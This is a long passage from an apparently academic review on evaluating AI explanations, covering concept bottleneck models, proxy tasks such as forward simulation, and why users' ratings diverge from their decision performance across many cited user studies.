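Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, can easily judge the concepts, and actively use the option to change them. Someone who is already sure that an email is a fraud has little reason to study an explanation. Someone who can't tell whether the email's tone is "operational" can't tell whether the model has made a mistake, and the option to change concepts doesn't help people who never use it.

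The sparrow task was less familiar to participants than the email task, and its concepts were clearer. Participants gave the highest possible confidence rating in 25% of their answers about emails and 12% of their answers about sparrows. When two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present, they agreed on 74% of the judgements for the emails and 90% for the sparrows. Because the tasks differed in both ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The email task was only slightly easier, with unaided accuracy of 76% compared with 73% for the sparrows.

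The conditions also fit some outcomes better than others. Error detection improved most clearly in the email task, which was familiar and had fuzzy concepts, among people who could not change anything. The blackjack players and the dermatologists in the melanoma follow-up also did better with explanations they could only read. Concepts can therefore help without active use, although interventions may require it.

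Another possible reason why changing concepts went with better answers about sparrows but not about emails is that correct concepts would barely improve the email model's labels. Bogani and colleagues calculated that if every concept had its recorded true value, the email model's accuracy would rise only from 92.3% to about 93%, while the sparrow model's would rise from 81.4% to 100%, partly because the dataset gives all birds of a species the same concept values. Even a user who corrected every concept would rarely have turned a wrong email label into a right one, however clear the concepts were. Similarly, clinicians in Furby and colleagues' study corrected the concepts and the label failed to improve. Designers can make this calculation before they recruit anyone, and if true concept values barely improve the labels, they have little reason to expect that users' corrections will.

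## Tasks that ask about the model instead of the decision

Every participant in Bogani and colleagues' studies had to make a decision, such as which species of sparrow was in a picture. Many other researchers use proxy tasks, which are artificial tasks that replace the real decision with questions about the model. The table shows what the three main kinds of proxy task would look like in the sparrow study.

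| Proxy task | Example question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output (forward simulation) | Which species will the model name for this bird? | The model's output |
| Recognising a concept | Does this bird have a striped chest? | Labels from human annotators |
| Naming the features the model uses | Does the colour of the chest affect the model's answer? | Tests in which researchers change one feature at a time |

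None of these questions is about the bird's actual species. When the model mistakes a Savannah sparrow for a Le Conte's, the correct answer in forward simulation is "Le Conte's", even though the model's decision is wrong. A participant could therefore predict every output correctly without noticing any of the model's errors.

### The argument for proxy tasks

Proxy tasks are cheap because lay people can do them after a short introduction. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on a study of 125 people. The tasks also have right answers, so researchers can score what people do instead of relying on what they say. In forward simulation, participants don't see the label beforehand, so they can't score well by copying it. A high score suggests they have learned something about how the model works. People who understand a model should be better at judging when to follow it.

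This argument tacitly assumes that people will use the understanding they show under instruction when they make a real decision. Buçinca and colleagues argue that they may not, because people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who has to predict an AI's answer must study the explanation, but someone who has to judge the fat content of a meal can ignore it. A proxy task may therefore measure what people can do with an explanation rather than what they will do with it. In the food experiments, even the explanation people preferred changed with the task.

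A high score doesn't always reflect understanding, either. If participants can see the explanation while they predict, it may reveal the answer, as the class numbers and scores probably did in Davoodi and colleagues' study. Many researchers therefore show explanations only during a training phase. People may also guess the output from what they already know. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 study, notes that forward simulation tests understanding only if people can't guess this way.

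### A direct test of the premise

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had the same people predict a model's output and then make a decision. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, with a weight for each feature, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

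People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model, but their better score on this proxy task did not lead to better decisions. They did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate on typical apartments.

The formulas even seemed to make people worse at catching errors. The model overvalued an invented apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see a formula, including that weight, corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. This doesn't show that understanding a model makes people worse at catching its errors, because the result rests mainly on one apartment and combines the two-feature formula with the eight-feature one, whose output people found hard to predict.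 A concept bottleneck model's weighted sum has the same form as these formulas, though they weren't concept explanations.

Proxy tasks can also give conflicting results. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had 173 people predict whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edit the review to make the model less sure of its answer. No explanation significantly improved their predictions. But people who had trained with highlighted words and a list of the 20 words most indicative of each class changed the model's answer on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had trained without explanations. Researchers who used only the prediction task, known as forward simulation, would have missed this benefit. The explanations consisted of words instead of higher-level concepts, but the same problem could arise with concepts.

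### Predicting a model's output from concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested forward simulation and concept recognition together. Their model sorted photographs into scenes, such as bedrooms. Participants looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see, such as "wall" or "person". The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score each of four possible scenes. Participants then picked the scene they thought the model would choose. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

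| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people ticked | Model's output predicted correctly | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Concepts gave people little or no advantage over plain examples, which were also quicker to use. But the study was too small to rule out a real benefit, since only 25 people used eight concepts and another 25 used examples. If the published spreads describe differences between participants, the margin of error on the 4.8-point difference is about 15 points.

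The researchers calculated each concept-group participant's prediction from the concepts they ticked. They counted the scene with the highest resulting score, not the scene the participant picked. They also used only photographs for which ticking every concept correctly would lead to the model's answer. A participant could therefore score 100% by recognising every concept, without knowing how the model worked, because the interface did the arithmetic. People with example photographs had to work out the answer themselves, yet the concept groups did only slightly better than they did.

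The fall in recognition from 71.7% to 56.8% suggests that decisions may get worse too, although good recognition wouldn't guarantee good decisions. Equal scores in forward simulation are less informative, because in the food experiments error detection differed even though those scores were equal.

### A preference based on a bar chart

Ramaswamy and colleagues separately asked participants how many concepts they would like an explanation to have. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a maximum of 32, partly for this reason.

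However, people chose based on how useful they were told the explanations were, not on their own experience. Each person had used only one kind of explanation, and nobody had done the task with 4 or 64 concepts. Before choosing, participants saw a bar chart of how often explanations of each length matched the model's output. Longer explanations matched it more often, but those figures were based on the assumption that the user would recognise every concept correctly.

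One participant favoured 32 concepts as "the most correct" option. But in the task, people with 32 concepts took more than two and a half times as long as people with eight, and their ticks predicted the model no better. The researchers had left out photographs for which the explanation didn't match the model, and longer explanations might have helped with those. The 82% figure shows that people dislike very long lists when they see them described, but not which length would be most useful to them or which they would prefer after trying several.

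### Naming the features a model uses

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues asked people which features mattered to a model. To be sure of the right answers, they generated pictures of two imaginary animals, both built from eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has the same pair moved outwards. In the training pictures, Stretchies also tended to be redder and have rounder blocks, so the model could learn to use colour and shape as well.

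The researchers then varied one feature at a time and recorded how the model's output changed. The legs' position had by far the largest effect, followed by colour and block shape. Varying the background or the animal's posture sometimes changed the output, but in no consistent direction, so the researchers counted both as irrelevant.

Each participant saw 50 images, arranged in one of three ways:

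- The concept group saw images grouped by concepts that an algorithm had found inside the model, with the matching regions highlighted. The concepts had no names.
- The grid group saw plain images in five columns, from those the model was very sure were Peekies to those it was very sure were Stretchies.
- The altered-image group saw pictures that gradually changed in ways that shifted the model's answer from one animal to the other.

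Participants judged whether each of five features was relevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers collected 240 complete responses and analysed 192 after removing people who had copied and pasted answers or seriously misunderstood the task.

| Feature | Concepts | Plain grid | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position (relevant) | 45.8% | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour (relevant) | 32.2% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
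| Block shape (relevant) | 32.2% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 18.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 32.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | 32.2% | 80.8% | 84.5% |

People who saw concepts judged the features correctly only 32% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw the plain grid. They would have scored 68% if they had reversed every answer, so the concepts misled them. The researchers excluded 21 of the 80 people in the concept group and nine of the 80 in the grid group, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the exclusions should have left the concept group with the people who understood the task best.

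The result was poor partly because highlighting shows where something is but not what matters about it. An animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting the animal could refer to any of them. Participants also expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One pointed out that if the legs mattered, the system should have marked only the legs and nearby blocks, but it marked at least the whole animal every time.

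These difficulties better explain why people missed relevant features than why 81% thought the background mattered. The highlights came from a coarse grid of 8 × 8 squares, so they may have spilled over the animals' edges. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34). Some of the errors therefore came from the explanation rather than the people who used it. A named concept such as "red body" would have avoided much of the ambiguity, so the result doesn't apply to the lists of named concepts in a concept bottleneck model.

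### Auditing and deciding

Sixt and colleagues' task suits auditing, in which someone checks what a model has learned before or during its use. They mention Twitter's image-cropping tool, which favoured white people over people of colour. Users discovered this by looking at how it cropped different pictures, much as participants used the plain grid. To find such a bias, an auditor needs to know which features affect the output in general, and the score on this task measures that knowledge.

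A person who makes decisions with a model's help, such as a birdwatcher identifying a bird, needs to know whether the model's label on a particular photograph is wrong. Knowing that the model relies too much on colour may help, because the birdwatcher can then be more careful with unusually coloured birds. But the model will still label many of those birds correctly, and it will make other mistakes that have nothing to do with colour. The task also gives participants as much time as they need to study 50 images for clues, which few people would do before each decision.

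The plain grid is a demanding comparison for an audit because an auditor could use it without any explanation method. It is less useful for a single decision. The concept group's low score is therefore strong evidence against using these particular concepts to audit a model, but it doesn't show much about whether concepts help people catch wrong labels.

### Language models in place of people

Some researchers save even more time by replacing human participants with language models. In the forward simulation task in *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a language model read about the concepts that a text classifier used, usually with some examples of the classifier's answers, and then predicted the classifier's answers to new texts. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7.

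The researchers used the results to rank five methods of finding concepts. The best one beat having no explanation in 65% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, and two others did worse than no explanation. But explanations helped only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". When the language model was given the real names, explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because it classified the texts without using the concepts.

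Anyone who chooses an explanation for human users from such a ranking has to make several assumptions:

1. People would predict the classifier best with the same explanations as the language model.
2. People's predictions would reflect their understanding of the classifier.
3. People would use that understanding when they make decisions.

Ordinary forward simulation already requires the last two, and language models add the first. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would produce a similar ranking. Three language models gave similar rankings, but they may resemble each other more than they resemble people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that simulated participants answer more accurately than real ones. This is a particular problem here because a participant that can do the classifier's job has little need for an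 explanation. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, and language models have improved greatly since then, so newer ones may be even more likely to solve the task without the concepts.

Researchers can test whether a trained algorithm is a good substitute for people on a task by having both do it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) makes this comparison for forward simulation and two other tasks. Even close agreement would not show that the tasks themselves are a good substitute for decisions.

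### A fraud experiment that reversed an earlier conclusion

A test that asks experts for a decision can still mislead if its conditions differ too much from their job. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts judge whether real online purchases were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then a model's risk score as well, and finally an explanation of the score. They were more accurate with the explanation than with the score alone, but most accurate with only the data.

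In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new transactions. They made several changes to bring it closer to the analysts' normal work:

- Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, as it did in practice, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague instead of having to accept or reject it.
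- The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.
- The number of transactions in each condition rose from 200 or 300 to 500.

The researchers also added two dummy explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. The real explanations came from three popular methods, each listing the six features that most influenced the score.

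| Information | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and real explanation (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 80.9–83.2% | 58–67 seconds |
| Data, score and dummy explanation (two kinds) | 9.0–9.7% | 81.2–82.7% | 56–62 seconds |

This time, the explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions compared with the risk score alone. Two of the three methods made the analysts significantly slower, by about 14 and 16 seconds per transaction. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

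The money-based measure matters because accuracy is a poor guide to how well analysts do this job. Since 15% of purchases were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every purchase would be 85% accurate, better than the result in any condition. But the researchers assumed that approving a fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the purchase, while wrongly blocking a customer costs only 0.8 times. The risk score raised accuracy by almost six points, mostly because the analysts blocked fewer honest customers. They caught about the same share of frauds as before, and the revenue lost did not fall appreciably.

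The new measure can't be the whole reason for the reversal, though, because explanations didn't improve accuracy either. The more realistic fraud rate, the option to pass cases on and the analysts' extra experience could each have contributed, and the experiment changed them all at once. It also had only three analysts, who always saw the explanations after the other conditions. With 500 transactions in each condition, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is nearly five percentage points, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The explanations listed ordinary data features instead of concepts, but there is no obvious reason why studies of concepts would avoid the same problem.

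### When the proxy is the job

A proxy task is the right measure when people will do the same task in practice. An auditor has to name the features a model uses. Someone who supervises an automated vehicle has to anticipate what it will do, so forward simulation tests a skill they need. A person who checks the concept labels in a training set has to recognise concepts. A security tester may try to change a model's answer with small edits, as Arora and colleagues' participants did. In these cases, the score measures performance on the real task, provided the model, materials and participants resemble those in the real job.

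Naming the features correctly is enough if an auditor only has to report biases. But if the auditor also decides whether the model goes into use, researchers need to score that decision too. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

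## Why ratings and performance come apart

Unlike proxy tasks, ratings have no right answers, so anything that makes an explanation more pleasant or convincing can raise them, whether or not it helps people make better decisions. Researchers have suggested several causes of the gap between ratings and performance, but they have tested most of them on explanations other than concepts and prototypes.

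### Effort

People may like an explanation because it saves them from thinking, even when thinking would have exposed an error. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised. On a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates, so participants could notice the error from its list, much as people can from a list of concepts.

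In two simple designs, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. In three "forcing" designs, people had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Each of the 199 participants used two randomly chosen designs.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
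| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success rate in cases where the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with the forcing ones, so forcing may have made people miss some correct answers.

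Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most with errors, but the average ratings support this only weakly. Simple and forcing designs clearly differed only in rated complexity. Trust and preference did not differ significantly between them, and people found the task equally difficult with both.

The conclusion rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Effort could explain this, but so could trust alone, because people who trust an AI follow its wrong advice more often. People who liked the system more also found the right ingredient less often when the AI was right. Copying the AI can't explain that, because it would have given them the right answer, so some people who gave high ratings may have been less careful.

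Another result fits the effort account less well. The researchers split participants into two halves by how much they said they enjoy demanding thinking. The half who enjoy it more trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75). The other half gave both kinds the same average trust rating, 3.93. If people dislike the forcing designs because they require thought, the half who enjoy thinking less should have disliked them more. Perhaps the extra steps annoyed people who would have thought for themselves anyway.

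An explanation can also help by saving effort, and ratings and performance may then rise together. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people adjust the settings of a simulated egg cooker, starting from an AI's recommendations. People cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. With explanations, they also found the task less mentally demanding (58.6 against 64.8 out of 100), felt they understood the system better and trusted it more. The explanations always came in the second half, so practice may account for part of each improvement.

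### Felt understanding

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They then answered a question that required this knowledge, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

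One proposed reason for the illusion is that people who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the whole system works. Concept explanations seem likely to produce the illusion because a concept list consists of named parts. Someone who reads that the sparrow model detected no striped chest has learned one input to the label, but not its weight or how close the model came to detecting stripes.

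The most direct test, reported in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), used a different kind of explanation. Participants saw 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the estimate. In a supervised study of 40 people and an online study of 107, participants' sense of understanding fell after the researchers examined it.

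When people's ratings fall after a test, they may have discovered specific gaps in their knowledge, or the test may have lowered their confidence more generally. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) found that people also rate their understanding of something lower after explaining an unrelated phenomenon. The drop in HIVE participants' ratings after they saw their scores fits either interpretation.

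People can also fail to report a real improvement. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after they saw explanations, yet told the researchers that their understanding had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard the second time. *Better Together?* also cites earlier research in which explanations of how a model works improved people's measured understanding but made them feel they understood less, apparently because the explanations contained so much information.

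The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that Hase and Bansal found no gain in measured understanding from prototypes or most other explanations they tested. It also reports that explanations tend to make people feel they understand more. But these results come largely from different studies, so they don't establish a gap between felt and measured understanding in the same people.

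The illusion misleads designers only if some explanations produce more of it than others, as the coloured words in Schuff and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. If it raised every rating by the same amount, the best explanation would still receive the highest rating.

### The mere presence of an explanation

Perhaps people are content with any explanation, whatever it contains. Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested this in the two studies mentioned earlier, which examined "placebic", or empty, explanations.

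*Beyond Satisfaction* reports an experiment in which 189 people were taught to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also received empty explanations, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. Another received useful ones, for example that this person will live long and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments. A third group received no explanations. Everyone then did ten test cases without explanations.

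On the test, people's answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was significant. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI after either kind of explanation, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. On separate questions about how much the explanations had helped, people rated the useful ones slightly higher, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.091).

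The researchers had also predicted that empty explanations would satisfy people more than none, but people who received them were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who received no explanations. In their earlier chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, ratings didn't differ significantly between any of the groups either. People still solved test puzzles better after useful explanations, which named the tactic behind a move, than after empty ones, which said only that the move was the best. Much of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which may have irritated people enough to cancel out any pleasure in receiving one.

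Both experiments therefore show that ratings can fail to separate useful explanations from useless ones, but not that the mere presence of an explanation pleases people. Better evidence for that comes from a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, cited in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, in which empty explanations in a nutrition app raised trust about as much as real ones.

None of these studies used concept explanations. An empty concept explanation for a sparrow might list a beak, wings and feathers, which the bird has but which don't help distinguish it from another species. Most people would probably notice that this list is uninformative, but they might not if it contained less obvious features that both species share.

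### Resemblance

One experiment, *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), did test concept explanations. Its 59 participants saw photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated AI called each scene dangerous or not dangerous, and five other photographs illustrated the supposed basis for its decision. For example, if all five showed a person close to the tracks, the AI had used distance, whereas varying distances meant it had not.

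Similarly, an AI that relies on the background may fail in a new place, so five photographs with the same background as the original are a bad sign. An instruction video warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Participants then rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
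| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action, such as walking | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI higher for using the three relevant features but did not rate it lower for using the background. Ratings were slightly higher when backgrounds repeated, though the difference was not significant overall. When the distances varied, however, participants gave significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same, so an AI that ignored the most important feature was rated higher for relying on the background. Only five of the 59 participants preferred varied backgrounds by five points or more, while 14 preferred repeated ones.

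Müller and Klausing suggest that participants replaced the hard question of what the AI had learned with the easier one of whether the pictures matched in ways that matter for danger. Participants may instead have answered the question they were asked. An AI that relies partly on scenery may still have "done its job" on the photograph in front of them, and they might have given different ratings if asked how it would perform at a different railway.

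The experiment also can't show that the preference harms decisions, because participants judged whether each of the AI's decisions was correct before they saw the five photographs. It does show that people may give a good rating to a concept explanation that reveals a flaw in the model, even after being warned about that kind of flaw.

### Missing feedback

Ratings might be a better guide to performance if people knew their results, which participants in the sparrow study never did.

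Showing people how well they perform doesn't seem to be enough to make their ratings reflect how useful an explanation is. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people saw the size of their error after every answer, even during the test. Those with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32). But the group with useful explanations did not give significantly higher ratings than the group with empty ones. People couldn't see how well they would have done with another explanation, so those who did well could credit whatever explanation they had received.

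People need to see their results with each explanation to know which one helps them more. The egg-cooking participants came close to this because they worked both with and without explanations and got feedback after every attempt. Their ratings rose along with their success. But none of these experiments gave feedback to some participants and not others, so the effect of feedback itself is untested.

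### When ratings do track performance

Ratings may be more informative about good explanations than about bad ones. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The AI looked for a peak or a dip in one part of each line, and a heat map was supposed to show which part. The heat map marked exactly the right part for one group, but for the others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area was correct. Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback and 20 test rounds without, and then rated five statements from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale.

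| Share of the marked area that was correct | Predictions correct | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the groups with the two worst explanations could barely predict the AI. Even so, more than a third of the people in those groups felt that they understood it. On average, groups with worse explanations still gave lower ratings.

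Within groups, the ratings were less useful. Ratings of the five statements correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but no statement's average correlation with the number of correct predictions exceeded 0.24. These correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct heat maps, and most were close to zero in the other groups.

The weak link between ratings and performance in the 70% and 55% groups is hardly surprising, because people in each group differed little in skill. If people guess on 20 questions with two options each, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5. The 85% group provides better evidence, because some of its members predicted the AI well and yet most of the correlations were near zero. But with about 50 people per group, each correlation has a margin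 of error of nearly 0.3 either way, so the contrast between fully correct and slightly wrong explanations needs confirmation from a larger study.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers et al.) provides similar evidence. It tested four explanations of a program that plays Ms. Pac-Man by asking 100 people which of four goals the program was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

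| Explanation | Goal identified correctly | Ease (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The explanation that led to the best performance was also the best liked. The reward chart came second in performance, and its low ratings are weaker evidence against relying on ratings than they seem. People who saw the chart did well on only one goal, losing a life, which they identified 50.5% of the time because it was the only goal with negative rewards. On the other three goals they averaged about 30%, not much better than guessing. Their low ratings may have been fair, since the chart was usually confusing.

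People also rated their confidence in each answer. With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% correct when people were unconfident to 60% when very confident. With the description of the next action, very confident answers were correct only 21% of the time. As in Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own performance matched their actual performance mainly when the explanation gave them enough information to succeed. This makes ratings hard to rely on, because researchers usually collect them to find out whether an explanation is good. Both experiments used proxy tasks, and neither tested concept explanations.

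### The case against ratings

The argument that ratings mislead has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers use ratings as evidence that an explanation is useful.
2. A useful explanation is one that leads to better decisions.
3. Ratings don't predict better decisions.
4. Ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is useful.

The argument's opening premise describes a common practice. According to Chromik and colleagues, researchers often assess explanations by asking people once for their opinion, with little incentive to reflect on it. But the argument doesn't apply to a researcher who reports only that people liked an explanation and claims nothing about its usefulness.

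The definition of usefulness in the second premise is too narrow. Chakraborty and colleagues note that explanations can also serve to build trust, persuade people to act or increase their satisfaction. People may also want to contest a decision. For example, a loan applicant who was refused may learn from a concept explanation that the model detected a missed payment that never happened, which is a reason to appeal. That explanation is useful to the applicant even if it doesn't help the bank's staff decide. Ratings would be a poor measure of this benefit too, since researchers could check whether applicants find the mistakes and whether their appeals succeed. Ratings are the right measure only when the aim is for people to feel a certain way, such as respected.

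Adoption raises a different difficulty for the second premise. An explanation can't improve decisions if people refuse to use it, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that people may resist their forcing designs. The total benefit depends on two things:

average benefit = share of people who use the explanation × average gain for those who do

Suppose one design raises accuracy by ten percentage points but only 40% of people use it, while another raises it by five points and 90% use it. The average benefit across everyone is 4 points for the first design and 4.5 for the second. Ratings would then be worth collecting even for someone who cares only about decisions, provided they predicted actual use. The forcing experiment recorded only whether people said they would like to use the system. If a design makes decisions worse, its popularity adds to the harm. As a compromise, Buçinca and colleagues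 propose a system that forces people to think only in the few cases where this is likely to improve the decision substantially.

The third premise has to be that ratings predict performance too unreliably to replace a test of it. The stronger claim, that ratings never predict performance, is false. Ratings and performance both rose in the egg-cooking experiment, and in the experiment on the fat content of meals, people gave higher ratings to an AI with explanations and also made better decisions with it.

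Defenders of ratings can reply that noisy measurement makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Statisticians describe this effect with a formula in which "reliability" is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't due to chance:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores)

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, luck probably accounts for more than 70% of the variation in scores in the 70% and 55% groups, about a third in the 85% group and only about 15% in the group with fully correct heat maps. The reliability of the scores in that last group is therefore around 0.85, and the strong correlations between the five statements suggest a reliability of roughly 0.74 for each statement. Correcting for both would raise the group's highest correlation between ratings and scores from 0.43 to 0.43/√(0.85 × 0.74), or about 0.54. Ratings would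 still account for only about 29% of the differences in performance. In the 85% group, most correlations were so close to zero that the correction would hardly change them. The strong correlations between the statements also don't show that they measure understanding, because someone with a good general impression of an explanation may agree with all five.

Noise also accounts poorly for ratings that favour the worse explanation. In the fat-content experiment, the same people preferred ingredient lists but caught 15 percentage points more errors when shown similar plates. Noise would occasionally produce such a mismatch, but there is a reason to expect it more often when the task is detecting errors. In the forcing experiment, people who trusted the AI more followed its wrong choice of ingredient more often, but did not follow its right advice significantly more often. An explanation that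 raises trust without helping people tell right advice from wrong can therefore earn better ratings and lead to more undetected errors. The reverse can happen when an explanation reveals a model's mistakes, which may be why people who corrected concepts in Bogani and colleagues' studies had a lower opinion of the model's ability.

The conclusion therefore holds more firmly for error detection than for overall accuracy, where a higher rating may be a modest reason to expect a better explanation, as it is with software interfaces. When people are trying to detect errors, a higher rating could mean either that they have found a better way to check the model or that they have stopped checking it.

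## Outcome measures recommended in place of ratings

Researchers have to score people's decisions to find out whether an explanation made people check more effectively or merely stop checking. They have proposed several scoring methods, which differ mainly in what a study has to record besides the final answers.

### Gain over the label alone

The simplest measure is the gain in accuracy over label-only support, calculated separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong. Bogani and colleagues break down their results this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten judged reliance similarly, by whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice.

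In the email study, people shown readable concepts scored 13 percentage points higher on mislabelled emails than people shown only the label. The published totals imply that on correctly labelled emails, people with concepts scored about 87% and people with only the label about 88%, a difference that could come from rounding. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong labels with almost no loss of accuracy on correct ones.

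Readers can estimate the overall gain for a model of a different accuracy by weighting the gains when the model is right and when it is wrong by how often each happens. The model was right on 80% of the emails participants saw, which gives 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 13, or about two points. It was right on 92.3% of the emails in its full test set, where the overall gain would be less than half a point if people behaved the same way.

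The weakness of this measure is that people may do better on one kind of item just because they have become more or less willing to agree with the model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. People may simply have agreed with the AI more, which raises the rate of appropriate reliance whenever most of the advice is right.

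### Sensitivity and bias

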